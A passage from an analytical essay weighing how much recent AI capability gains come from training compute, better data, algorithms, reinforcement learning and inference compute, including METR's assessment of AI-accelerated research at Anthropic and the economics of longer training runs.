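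Some of the measured gain also comes from using more inference compute in place of training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, is smaller than Qwen2.5-72B but can use more compute to answer the same questions because it produces many more tokens. Training compute alone used to be a reasonable measure of the compute a capability requires, but for reasoning models it leaves out a growing part.

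The regression by Mertens and colleagues showed the same contrast. The Rosetta Stone estimate of 6-fold, which covers non-distilled frontier models, is also well below the 16- to 60-fold catch-up estimate. But the methods differ in other ways, and when Ho and Denain's team tracked falling compute directly, their central estimate was 10-fold, with a range from 2- to 400-fold.

The same distinction matters for Sara Hooker's essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, one of the best-known statements of the case against compute. Hooker formerly led Cohere Labs and was a research scientist at Google DeepMind (MBI Deep Dives, *Scaling Law Skepticism*). Her 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, had already asked whether bigger is always better. *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain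 and changing quickly, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, repeats two of its examples: Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters.

These are cases of catch-up, since none of the four models led the field when the comparison was made. They also compare parameters, not training compute. Llama 3 8B has about one twenty-second of Falcon's parameters, but by the rule of thumb for pretraining, it would have taken just as much compute if Meta had used 22 times as many tokens. Developers train small models on far more text than they used to, so the gap in compute is smaller than the gap in size. The examples are good evidence that size is a poor guide to capability, but much weaker evidence on whether anyone could have built the best model of 2026 with the compute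 of 2023.

Dubach also reports Hooker's point that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not performance on actual tasks. This is a stronger objection to the compute view, because loss can fall smoothly without useful skills improving as smoothly.

### Data as the larger part

The machine learning researcher Beren Millidge makes the most developed argument for data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He proposes dividing progress into compute, algorithms and data. Everything except compute is usually called "algorithmic", which he argues hides the most important part, data. He can think of few algorithmic improvements that have had a large effect in recent years, apart from the move to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which also depends on good data.

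Millidge's main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. The two have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes this almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, whereas Llama 2's was mostly lightly filtered web pages. He also cites Phi, Microsoft's series of small models trained largely on synthetic data. Phi may well be why Microsoft came out so far ahead in Mertens and colleagues' comparison of how efficiently developers use compute.

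Part of the improvement in the Qwen example comes from additional compute. As Millidge says, the newer dataset is also bigger, and training a model of the same size on more tokens takes proportionally more compute.

In a later essay, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge explains how better data could have such a large effect. A model learns the most common patterns in its training data first and the rarer ones later. Advanced mathematics is rare in ordinary web text, so a model learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before it can do much mathematics. Only a very large model trained for a long time learns advanced mathematics from such text. If the developer fills the dataset with mathematics, a much smaller model can learn it. The model also doesn't need to start with easy material. Good models often predict difficult mathematical text better than a random blog, because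 the mathematics follows a stricter structure.

On this account, more compute would still improve a model trained on ordinary web text, but very slowly for the skills developers care about most, and better data makes the same compute go further. Millidge says both essays are based partly on experience and "vibes". He also points out that much of the new data closely resembles the benchmarks, and he compares the models to a child whose whole upbringing has been designed around one test. Some of the measured progress may therefore reflect preparation for the benchmarks.

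AI developers spend heavily on training data, which suggests they believe it improves their models. Millidge put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each in 2025, most of it apparently from large AI developers. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data-related costs. The money pays doctors, lawyers, scientists and other experts to write questions, worked answers and explanations. It also pays for RL environments, which are simulated settings where a model can attempt tasks and receive a score. Some are near-exact copies of websites such as Amazon or Airbnb. The spending doesn't show how much the data adds to capability compared with chips, on which developers spend more.

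### An experiment that separates data from algorithms

Millidge suggested training old and new recipes on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the improvement comes from. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post on the website of the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel, reports a small version of this experiment.

The researchers chose one publicly known model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages recommended by Reddit users, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets up to 1e19 FLOP, choosing the best balance of parameters and tokens for each combination. They tested the models on ten fairly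 easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Prediction loss would not have worked as a measure because the datasets differ in difficulty.

At the largest budget, the change in data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and the change in recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Data therefore accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

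This is the best evidence for the data-first view, because the researchers varied the data and the recipe separately. But their largest runs used about one fifty-millionth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, and they give good reasons to expect a different balance at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully selected data. A large model can absorb much more text and may do better with a bigger dataset of lower average quality than with many passes over a small clean one. Many model improvements are also meant to keep very large runs stable and fast, which brings no benefit in a run of 1e19 FLOP. According to the post, the main contribution of model research was making larger amounts of compute usable.

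The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a 2020s dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than the 2019 dataset, probably because the tests mostly measure knowledge of ordinary English prose. The experiment left out synthetic and expert-written data, which are central to Millidge's argument, so it may understate what frontier developers gain from data.

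*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about algorithms. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the correct choice of its settings, total less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. As a check, the essay considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall. The essay suggests this could combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the hardware, and 8-fold from better data. The author reports no experience training language models, and these factors are guesses chosen to fit the total. Even so, the factors show that a large fall in cost is compatible with modest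 progress in algorithms.

There is also evidence that better data isn't the main cause of efficiency gains. Epoch AI notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data but still find very fast gains. Ho is therefore not convinced that better data is enough to explain them.

### What the short lag of open-weight models shows

Patel argues more broadly in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that models have improved mainly because developers have given them more and better data, covering one skill after another. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example. By his estimate, a person encounters about 200 million words or word-like tokens before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models would not close this gap, because under a standard scaling law even an infinitely large model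 would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same loss.

Patel supports this by pointing to how quickly competitors catch up. Epoch AI had reported that open-weight models trail the best closed models by only about four months. Patel reasons that followers can easily copy data by collecting a leading model's outputs through its public interface, but cannot copy training tricks and fine details of architecture this way. If those were the main source of progress, he argues, catching up would take longer.

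The inference is weak, because distillation transfers skills whatever their source. Even if a leading model were better only because its developer used ten times the compute, its answers would be better training material than anything the follower had before, and the follower would close much of the gap by training on them. A short lag shows that capabilities are easy to copy once they exist, but not what created them.

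Algorithms spread as well. DeepSeek has published its designs in detail, and the experiment on Patel's own website uses a new public recipe for each year. Published methods could shorten the lag even without distillation. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese developers keep up with American ones.

A four-month lag may not require much copying. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 2.2 in four months. A follower with slightly less than half the leader's training compute and access to the same improvements, whether in data or algorithms, would therefore be about four months behind. If open-weight developers prepare their models more heavily for benchmarks, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

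Patel's argument about what models learn from does not depend on the lag. The spending on expert data and the small-scale experiment are both better evidence for it.

### Gains that do not multiply

Even if these yearly rates were correct, multiplying them over several years could be a mistake. Suppose a developer finds a way to learn arithmetic with a tenth of the compute, then does the same for translation a year later and for programming the year after that. Multiplying the three gains gives a thousandfold improvement, but the compute needed to learn each skill has fallen only tenfold.

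Some real improvements may resemble this example. A strict filter that helps a small model can stop helping when a larger model needs more text than the filter lets through. Data written for one generation of benchmarks loses its value when developers move to harder tasks. These improvements help the models of their time but then stop counting toward the cumulative gain, unlike cheaper chips, which remain cheaper for every later model.

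Other improvements clearly last. The transformer still beats the designs it replaced, and by more at larger scales. RL for reasoning and a better balance between parameters and tokens also continue to help. People disagree about how much of the measured gain comes from lasting improvements, and nobody seems to have a reliable figure.

The small-scale experiment gives one reason for caution about multiplying separate gains, even when they are measured on the same benchmarks at the same scale. The gains of 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes would multiply to 44-fold. But when the researchers compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, they found a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years.

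This matters more for forecasts than for explaining a single year. Efficiency could rise tenfold in the coming year without keeping up that rate for six years, which would be a millionfold gain. *pretraining progress is mostly data* raises a related concern because most of the datasets it tested were selected from the same web crawl, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. After that, further gains would depend on new data from people or models.

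### The compute behind the data

Better data often takes compute to produce, which weakens the contrast between the two. Patel's explanation of progress includes the compute that developers use to create data. He describes RL as a way of generating data, in which the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. The compute used for those attempts already counts as training compute.

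When a developer uses one model to write training text for another, published estimates usually count only the compute used to train the second model. Epoch AI warns that this makes efficiency gains look larger than they are. In the DistilBERT example, training the smaller "student" model took 3% of the compute used to train its "teacher", but a developer starting from nothing would have to train both, using 103% of the teacher's compute. This approach saves compute only if the teacher already exists or is used to train many students.

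Selecting data can also take compute. Developers train classifiers to predict which pages will help a model, and they test candidate datasets by training small models on them. So if capability rose in a year when the final training runs barely grew, the developer could still have used much more compute overall that year.

Expert-written data is the main exception, because producing it requires money and skilled labour instead of chips. Millidge thinks spending on it may be growing about as fast as spending on compute, three- to fourfold a year, but from a much lower base. A developer with a fixed supply of chips could keep buying such data, but it would have less compute to generate more examples from it with models, or to train a model on it through RL.

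## The case that reinforcement learning and inference explain the recent speed-up

Some researchers argue that compute still drives progress but that developers now spend it differently. On this view, pretraining drove progress until about 2024, and most of the gains since then have come from compute spent on RL and on long reasoning when models are used. For example, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with about 6.6e25 FLOP (with a range from 2e25 to 2e26), roughly three times as much as GPT-4. At the usual fivefold yearly growth, training compute would have increased nearly 50-fold in the 29 months between the two releases. Yet by METR's original estimates, the time horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 to 137 minutes for GPT-5.

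### The break in the trend

Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the best ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the bend falls on 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date (90% interval: 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year afterwards (13 to 18), which is 1.85 times as fast. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40%, from October 2024.

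Epoch AI's estimate for the start of the speed-up is April 2024, with a 90% interval that ends in August. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, which makes it harder to credit them with the speed-up. But the estimate may be early because of the method, which requires the two parts of the fitted line to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump in scores, the line would have to get steeper before the jump.

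Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best overall choice was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

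Epoch AI's latest trends, mentioned earlier, are 14 points a year for models with reasoning and 6 for those without, based on scores as of 1 September 2026. The trend line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the old rate, and has stayed straight since. Extending it to September 2026 gives a score of 165, and GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166.

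The comparison may attribute too much of the speed-up to reasoning models. Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so any later improvement in data or pretraining also makes the trend for reasoning models steeper. The speed-up may also cover fewer skills than it appears to, because the three measures that show it rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and RL therefore works well. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, shows no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. However, it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show an acceleration that did occur.

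DeepSeek's models offer a cleaner comparison, because DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training raised total training compute by 18%, from 3.4e24 to 4.0e24 FLOP. The ECI score rose from 133.1 to 139.7, about as much as the non-reasoning frontier gained in a year. But R1 writes much longer answers than V3, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL itself and how much from extra inference compute.

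### Separating RL from longer answers

Toby Ord tried to separate the two in October 2025. He used Epoch AI's benchmark results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed to be its base. For MATH level 5, a set of hard competition problems, his calculation has four steps:

1. Plot the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it produces, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line.
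2. Find the height of that line at the answer length of the older model. It is 6 percentage points above the older model's actual score. Since the length is the same, Ord credits these 6 points to RL.
3. Follow the line to the reasoning model's longest answers, which are about 30 times as long. This adds 28 points, which he credits to inference.
4. Divide 28 by the total of 34. Inference accounts for 82% of the gain.

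On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, he found that 9 points came from RL and 15 from inference, so inference's share was 63%. On a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, 4 points came from RL and 45 from inference, so inference's share was 92%.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested that RL and inference each supplied about half of the improvement. They attributed to RL the improvement that remained when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode was off. But even in that mode, the model's answers were about twice as long as the older model's, so some of the improvement they attributed to RL came from longer answers. Ord's method corrects for this. It still depends on one pair of models from one company, and on a straight line that can't continue once scores approach 100%. Ord acknowledges the second problem and says an S-shaped curve would still leave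 inference with the larger share.

### What more RL buys

Later that month, Ord estimated how quickly more RL improves a model. His main evidence was a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's score on AIME problems against RL compute and against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord judged that both covered about a 100-fold range on a logarithmic scale. Over that range, increasing inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

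A tenfold increase in RL compute raises scores about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much RL compute. A graph from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, supports the estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. As a rule of thumb, using ten times the RL compute improves scores about as much as letting the model reason three times as long.

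All these figures describe the first reasoning models. Ord found that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its performance on two benchmarks. This fits his rule if OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for GPT-5 as for o3, but OpenAI has not confirmed that ratio, and GPT-5 probably differs from o3 in other ways. Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for the models of 2026. It would require a base model and a successor that differs only in its RL training, and developers rarely release such pairs.

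### Why an RL catch-up is temporary

RL improved the first reasoning models with little additional compute because developers had used so little compute on it before. The table shows how total training compute changes if pretraining compute stays the same and RL compute grows tenfold at each step.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the previous row |
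|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

Ord estimates that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises a benchmark score by roughly 15 percentage points when the score is in the middle of its range. Going from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute adds little to total training compute, but going from 100% to 1,000% multiplies the total by 5.5.

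Suppose a developer starts with RL compute at 1% of pretraining compute and increases it tenfold every six months. After a year, the two are equal, and the benchmark score has risen by 30 points. From then on, RL compute can't grow much faster than the whole training budget. If the budget grows fivefold a year, the score rises by only about 10 points the next year. The developer keeps the 30 points, but progress is about a third as fast as in the first year.

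Ord thought in October 2025 that this point was near. A chart xAI showed at the Grok 4 launch in July had suggested that RL already used as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI treats this as the upper end of a range that starts at 10%. Ord expected OpenAI and others to get perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute after GPT-5.

No slowdown has appeared in the ECI since then. This doesn't refute the arithmetic, because other sources of progress could have taken over. RL methods may have become more efficient, and models can work on a task for longer. Pretraining may also have contributed. Ord assumed it had stalled, but OpenAI's later figures show the prediction loss of its base models falling much faster from early 2026. His forecast that progress from compute would slow looks weaker than his explanation of why the first RL gains needed so little compute.

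### Two companies, two dates

A trend for the whole frontier can hide differences between developers. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each roughly doubled its pace once, at different dates. If so, neither company has kept accelerating, as one might expect if each had sped up by adopting a new method.

Epoch AI's scores partly support this. OpenAI's best score rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, counting only models without reasoning, and by 13 a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. But Anthropic's best score was already rising by about 12 points a year before it had a reasoning model. It rose by an average of 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 18 from there to Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. OpenAI's pace also increased in that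 last year, to about 17 points, so it sped up more than once. Individual scores are uncertain by around 3 points in either direction, which makes any rate measured over a single year imprecise.

The rival explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that coding agents and other AI tools made its research faster. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR found that Anthropic's models, measured on the company's own version of the ECI, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the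 current speed-up to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

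The size of the speed-up also depends on which models are included and where the break in the trend is placed. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it includes all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An earlier analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, reports Anthropic's own figures up to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The company's progress sped up 1.86 times if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it is one model later, because Mythos Preview alone then determines the new slope.

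Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several possible causes of a single unusually good model, including chance, Anthropic catching up after lagging on the ECI, and an exceptionally large increase in that model's training compute. The unreleased models that METR saw make a one-off jump less likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could reflect a single step at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Infobae reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal rate would look like an acceleration.

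Estimates of how much AI helps researchers leave room for other causes of the recent speed-up. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times at the time of writing. An engineer who works 1.6 times as fast doesn't make the whole company progress 1.6 times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives a higher estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and he calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

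Bot Mutiny reports that METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. RL could be one of them. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to RL without growing its total training compute any faster. RL and AI help with research are also compatible explanations, since coding agents can help researchers build better RL tasks, and better RL produces more capable agents.

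### Reasoning for longer than in training

Another possible cause is that newer models make better use of very long reasoning. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that benefit from use-time compute only up to the amount they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it, an ability he calls compute extrapolation. If a developer trains a model with RL on chains of reasoning up to 100,000 tokens long, raising the limit to a million tokens at use time helps only if the model has this ability. The model can then solve problems that need far more work than any it practised on.

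Tillman measures the training limit in a way that ignores a few exceptionally long tasks. He sets it at N, the amount of compute per task such that tasks using no more than N account for 99% of all training compute. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. The slope, p, compares the actual improvement with what the trend below N would predict:

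performance at F = f(N) + p × (f(F) − f(N))

F is the compute used on a task, f is the curve fitted to results from compute below N, and p is the share of the predicted gain above N that the model achieves. If the curve predicts a rise from 60% to 70% at ten times N, but the model reaches only 65%, then p is 0.5. A model that doesn't improve with compute above N has a p of 0.

Tillman thinks there is good evidence that o1 and R1 were limited to their training range, and that developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, perhaps just in some fields. Extrapolation should be easier in mathematics or computer security, where a model can recognise partial progress, than in work where quality is hard to judge. Outsiders can seldom test for it because they don't know how much compute a developer used per task in training. If Tillman's dating is right, Ord's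 measurements come from models without this ability and may understate what inference now contributes.

### How the accounting changes the answer

RL counts as training compute, unlike inference at use time, but a gain that appears only with long answers depends on both, because RL teaches a model to use long reasoning productively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have gained 28 points simply by writing 30 times as much. Ord's result for MATH level 5 shows that whether training compute is the main driver depends on how one counts such gains.

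| Way of counting the 34 points | Credit | Is training compute the main driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold answer length fixed | RL 6, inference 28 | No, inference compute is |
| Remove RL and see what is lost | RL nearly all 34 | Training is, but the amount of compute was small |
| Compare growth in training FLOP | Efficiency nearly all 34 | No, training compute barely grew |
| Add training and inference compute together | Compute nearly all 34 | Compute is, mostly at use time |

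Ord estimated that RL for the first reasoning models used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. On the logarithmic scale used to divide credit, a 1% increase in training compute is 0.004 powers of ten, while a 30-fold increase in inference compute is about 1.5. Studies that record only training FLOP leave out inference compute, so they attribute nearly the whole gain to better algorithms or data. This is how people looking at the same scores can disagree about whether reasoning models owe their success to algorithms or compute.

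The same RL technique may look like a gain in efficiency or a result of scale, depending on how much compute RL already uses. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute hardly affects the total, so the resulting gain looks like efficiency. A similar gain looks like the result of scale when RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, because the same tenfold increase then multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

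A developer pays for training once, but an answer 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much on every use. How far inference spending can replace training spending depends on compute extrapolation, a model's ability to benefit from reasoning for longer than it did in training. If a model has this ability, a developer that has stopped training it can still get better results by spending more on each task, up to the model's ceiling. Otherwise the developer must first train the model on longer reasoning, so training compute limits what inference can add.

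## The argument that training need not be fast

Even if training compute limits what a model can do, a developer doesn't have to carry out the operations quickly. What a model learns depends on the calculations, not on how many days they took. The argument for slow training has four steps:

1. The compute of a run is a rate multiplied by a time, so a developer can trade one for the other.
2. A developer that needs a new base model only once a year, or less often, can let one run fill most of that interval.
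3. The same total then needs fewer chips at once.
4. A capable model may therefore require a great deal of compute, but it does not require fast training.

### Trading chips for time

The 90-day run on 100,000 H100s described earlier uses about 3e26 FLOP. A commenter on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* gives the same estimate for GPT-4.5. The table shows how many chips it would take to reach that total in runs of other lengths, at the same utilisation.

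| Run length | H100s needed for about 3e26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 100,000 |
| 180 days | 50,000 |
| 270 days | 33,000 |
| 365 days | 25,000 |

A 270-day training run fits into a yearly release cycle and leaves about three months for post-training and testing. It needs about a third as much electrical power as a 90-day run, but uses roughly the same total energy.

A slow training run takes the same 9 million chip-days as a fast one, so it doesn't free any computing for other purposes. A company that owns 100,000 chips can train on all of them for 90 days and then use them all for other work for 180 days, or it can train on a third of them for 270 days and use the rest throughout. Slow training mainly benefits a developer that can't obtain 100,000 chips, or the power to run them, at one time.

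Using fewer chips has a technical advantage too. Chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, which limits how many a run can use effectively. The largest runs are also too big for a single site. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. A run that needs only a third of the chips is more likely to fit in one cluster, where it may achieve higher utilisation.

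Longer training runs can make up for having fewer chips only to a point, however. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, GPT-4 was pretrained on about 24,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, with a combined peak of 7.2e18 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would need more than three years to perform 3e26 operations.

Published discussions tend to contain only parts of this argument. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* asks whether retraining would hold back AI systems that improve AI software. It points out that a developer can use a twofold efficiency gain to halve the length of a training run instead of making a smarter model. This works only if the developer can spread the training over enough chips. By the same arithmetic, the developer could keep the run the same length and halve the number of chips.

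Lockwood (2026) reaches a similar-sounding conclusion in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*. He recounts how Microsoft and OpenAI built a massive supercomputer for the successor to GPT-4, and how OpenAI used its full capability to train GPT-4.5. He thought the model wasn't very good, and OpenAI deprecated it two months after release. Lockwood argues that so much compute was not worth having, whereas the argument for slow training is that developers can use the same total compute over a longer time.

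GPT-4.5 is also weak evidence for Lockwood's conclusion. The commenter who estimated its compute considers it very impressive compared with the original GPT-4. GPT-4.5 looked disappointing beside newer models that used better methods, and OpenAI had not released a reasoning version of it.

### Why a later start can beat a longer run

Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, published in 2022, makes the main counter-argument. A long run has to start early, with the chips and methods available at the time. A competitor that starts later and finishes on the same day has less training time, but better chips and methods. Once the first run exceeds a certain length, the competitor's better chips and methods outweigh its lost time.

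The simplest version considers only chips. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed release date, and the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. Chips bought a time L before the release are then worse than those on sale at the release by a factor of e^(−gL). They work for a time L, so the number of operations per dollar is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

If the developer delays the start by a day, the run loses a fraction 1/L of its length (with L in days), but the chips improve by a fraction g (the rate per day). Delay pays as long as g is greater than 1/L. The two effects cancel when

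L = 1/g

Calculus gives the same answer: the derivative of the first expression is (1 − gL) × e^(−gL), which is zero at L = 1/g.

The continuous rate, g, is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, g is ln 1.4, or 0.34, and the best run length is about three years. With the slightly slower hardware progress that Epoch AI assumed in 2022 (g = 0.28), the best length is about three and a half years. Training could be slow and still stay well within either limit.

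Efficiency gains shorten it considerably. If the developer fixes the training recipe at the start, a later start gets a better recipe as well as better chips. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their continuous rates add:

best run length = 1 / (hardware rate + efficiency rate)

The following table applies this to several growth rates.

| Yearly improvement in chips | Yearly efficiency gain | Sum of continuous rates | Best run length |
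|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | None | 0.34 | 36 months |
| 1.35-fold | 3-fold | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 1.44 | 8.4 months |
| 1.4-fold | 10-fold | 2.64 | 4.5 months |

The second row uses the central values from Epoch AI's more recent analysis, which gives the same limit of 8.6 months, often quoted as about nine, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. The interval reflects uncertainty about hardware and about efficiency gains, which Epoch AI put at 2- to 6-fold a year. Anson Ho's later best guess of 10-fold is above that range and would roughly halve the limit.

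Efficiency gains affect the best run length much more than hardware gains do. If chips did not improve, the best length at a threefold yearly efficiency gain would rise only from 8.4 to 10.9 months. The same 10.9-month limit applies to a developer whose cluster is fixed, perhaps because it can't buy more or better chips. Waiting would still give it better training methods, so it would do better to start later than to train for longer than that. With a tenfold yearly efficiency gain, its best run length would be 5.2 months.

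### What a slow run gives up

A twelve-month run isn't a serious mistake even when the best length is eight months, because the curve is fairly flat near its peak. The loss depends on how far past the peak a run goes. The table shows the effective compute a developer gets for a given amount spent on chips, as a percentage of the most it could get by the same release date. Both columns assume that chips improve 1.4-fold a year.

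| Run length | Efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Efficiency improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 68% | 93% |
| 6 months | 95% | 96% |
| 9 months | 100% | 74% |
| 12 months | 93% | 51% |
| 18 months | 68% | 21% |

At the slower rate of progress, a year-long run is nearly as good as a run of the best length, and better than a three-month run. The year-long run achieves about half of what the developer could have had if progress is at the faster rate.

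In the worked example, the 270-day run must start 180 days before the 90-day run to finish on the same day. Both perform 3e26 operations, but if the developer can't change the recipe after the start, the slow run misses 180 days of efficiency gains. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, those gains amount to a factor of 1.7, so the slow run would need about 57,000 chips to match the fast one, still far fewer than the fast run's 100,000. At 10-fold a year, the factor is 3.1, and the slow run would need about 104,000 chips, slightly more than the fast run.

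The case for slow training therefore depends heavily on the disputed rate of efficiency gains, and also on whether a developer gets those gains just by waiting. If most of them come from scale-dependent innovations, as Gundlach and colleagues argue for the years up to 2023, a developer gains little by starting later at the same scale. The highest estimates also measure catch-up progress. Both points suggest that a frontier developer loses less by starting early than the tenfold rate implies, but nobody has measured that loss directly.

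Long runs carry other risks. Epoch AI notes that uncertainty about future hardware and funding is a reason not to commit resources to one project for long. Hardware also fails during training. When Meta trained its language model OPT on 128 servers, the team could not keep training going for more than a day or two at a time, according to its logbook. Such failures don't clearly favour short runs, since their number should depend mostly on total chip time, which is the same in both versions of the example. But a mistake in the data or code delays a slow run more. If the developer has to discard half of a run, it loses 45 days in the fast version and 135 in the slow one.

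### How much longer runs have become

Developers have already been training models for longer. Epoch AI examined 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. The length of their training runs grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% interval: 1.3 to 1.5). Epoch AI also estimates that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

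The two figures come from different calculations. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.4 times a year is about a fifth of growth of 5 times a year, so the one-third share does not follow from the yearly trend since 2020 alone.

If the trend continues, run length will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs would then stop adding to compute growth, which would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 (5 divided by 1.4) unless developers add chips faster than they have so far. Epoch AI suggests they could do this by building clusters more quickly or spreading runs across more of them.

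A single developer can increase its training compute by lengthening its training run, but it can't keep doing so indefinitely. Suppose it keeps its 100,000 chips and lengthens its run from 90 days to 270, which triples its training compute. At growth of 5 times a year, frontier training compute triples in ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years, so the longer run is equivalent to about eight months of growth. Tripling compute again this way would require a run of 810 days, more than two years.

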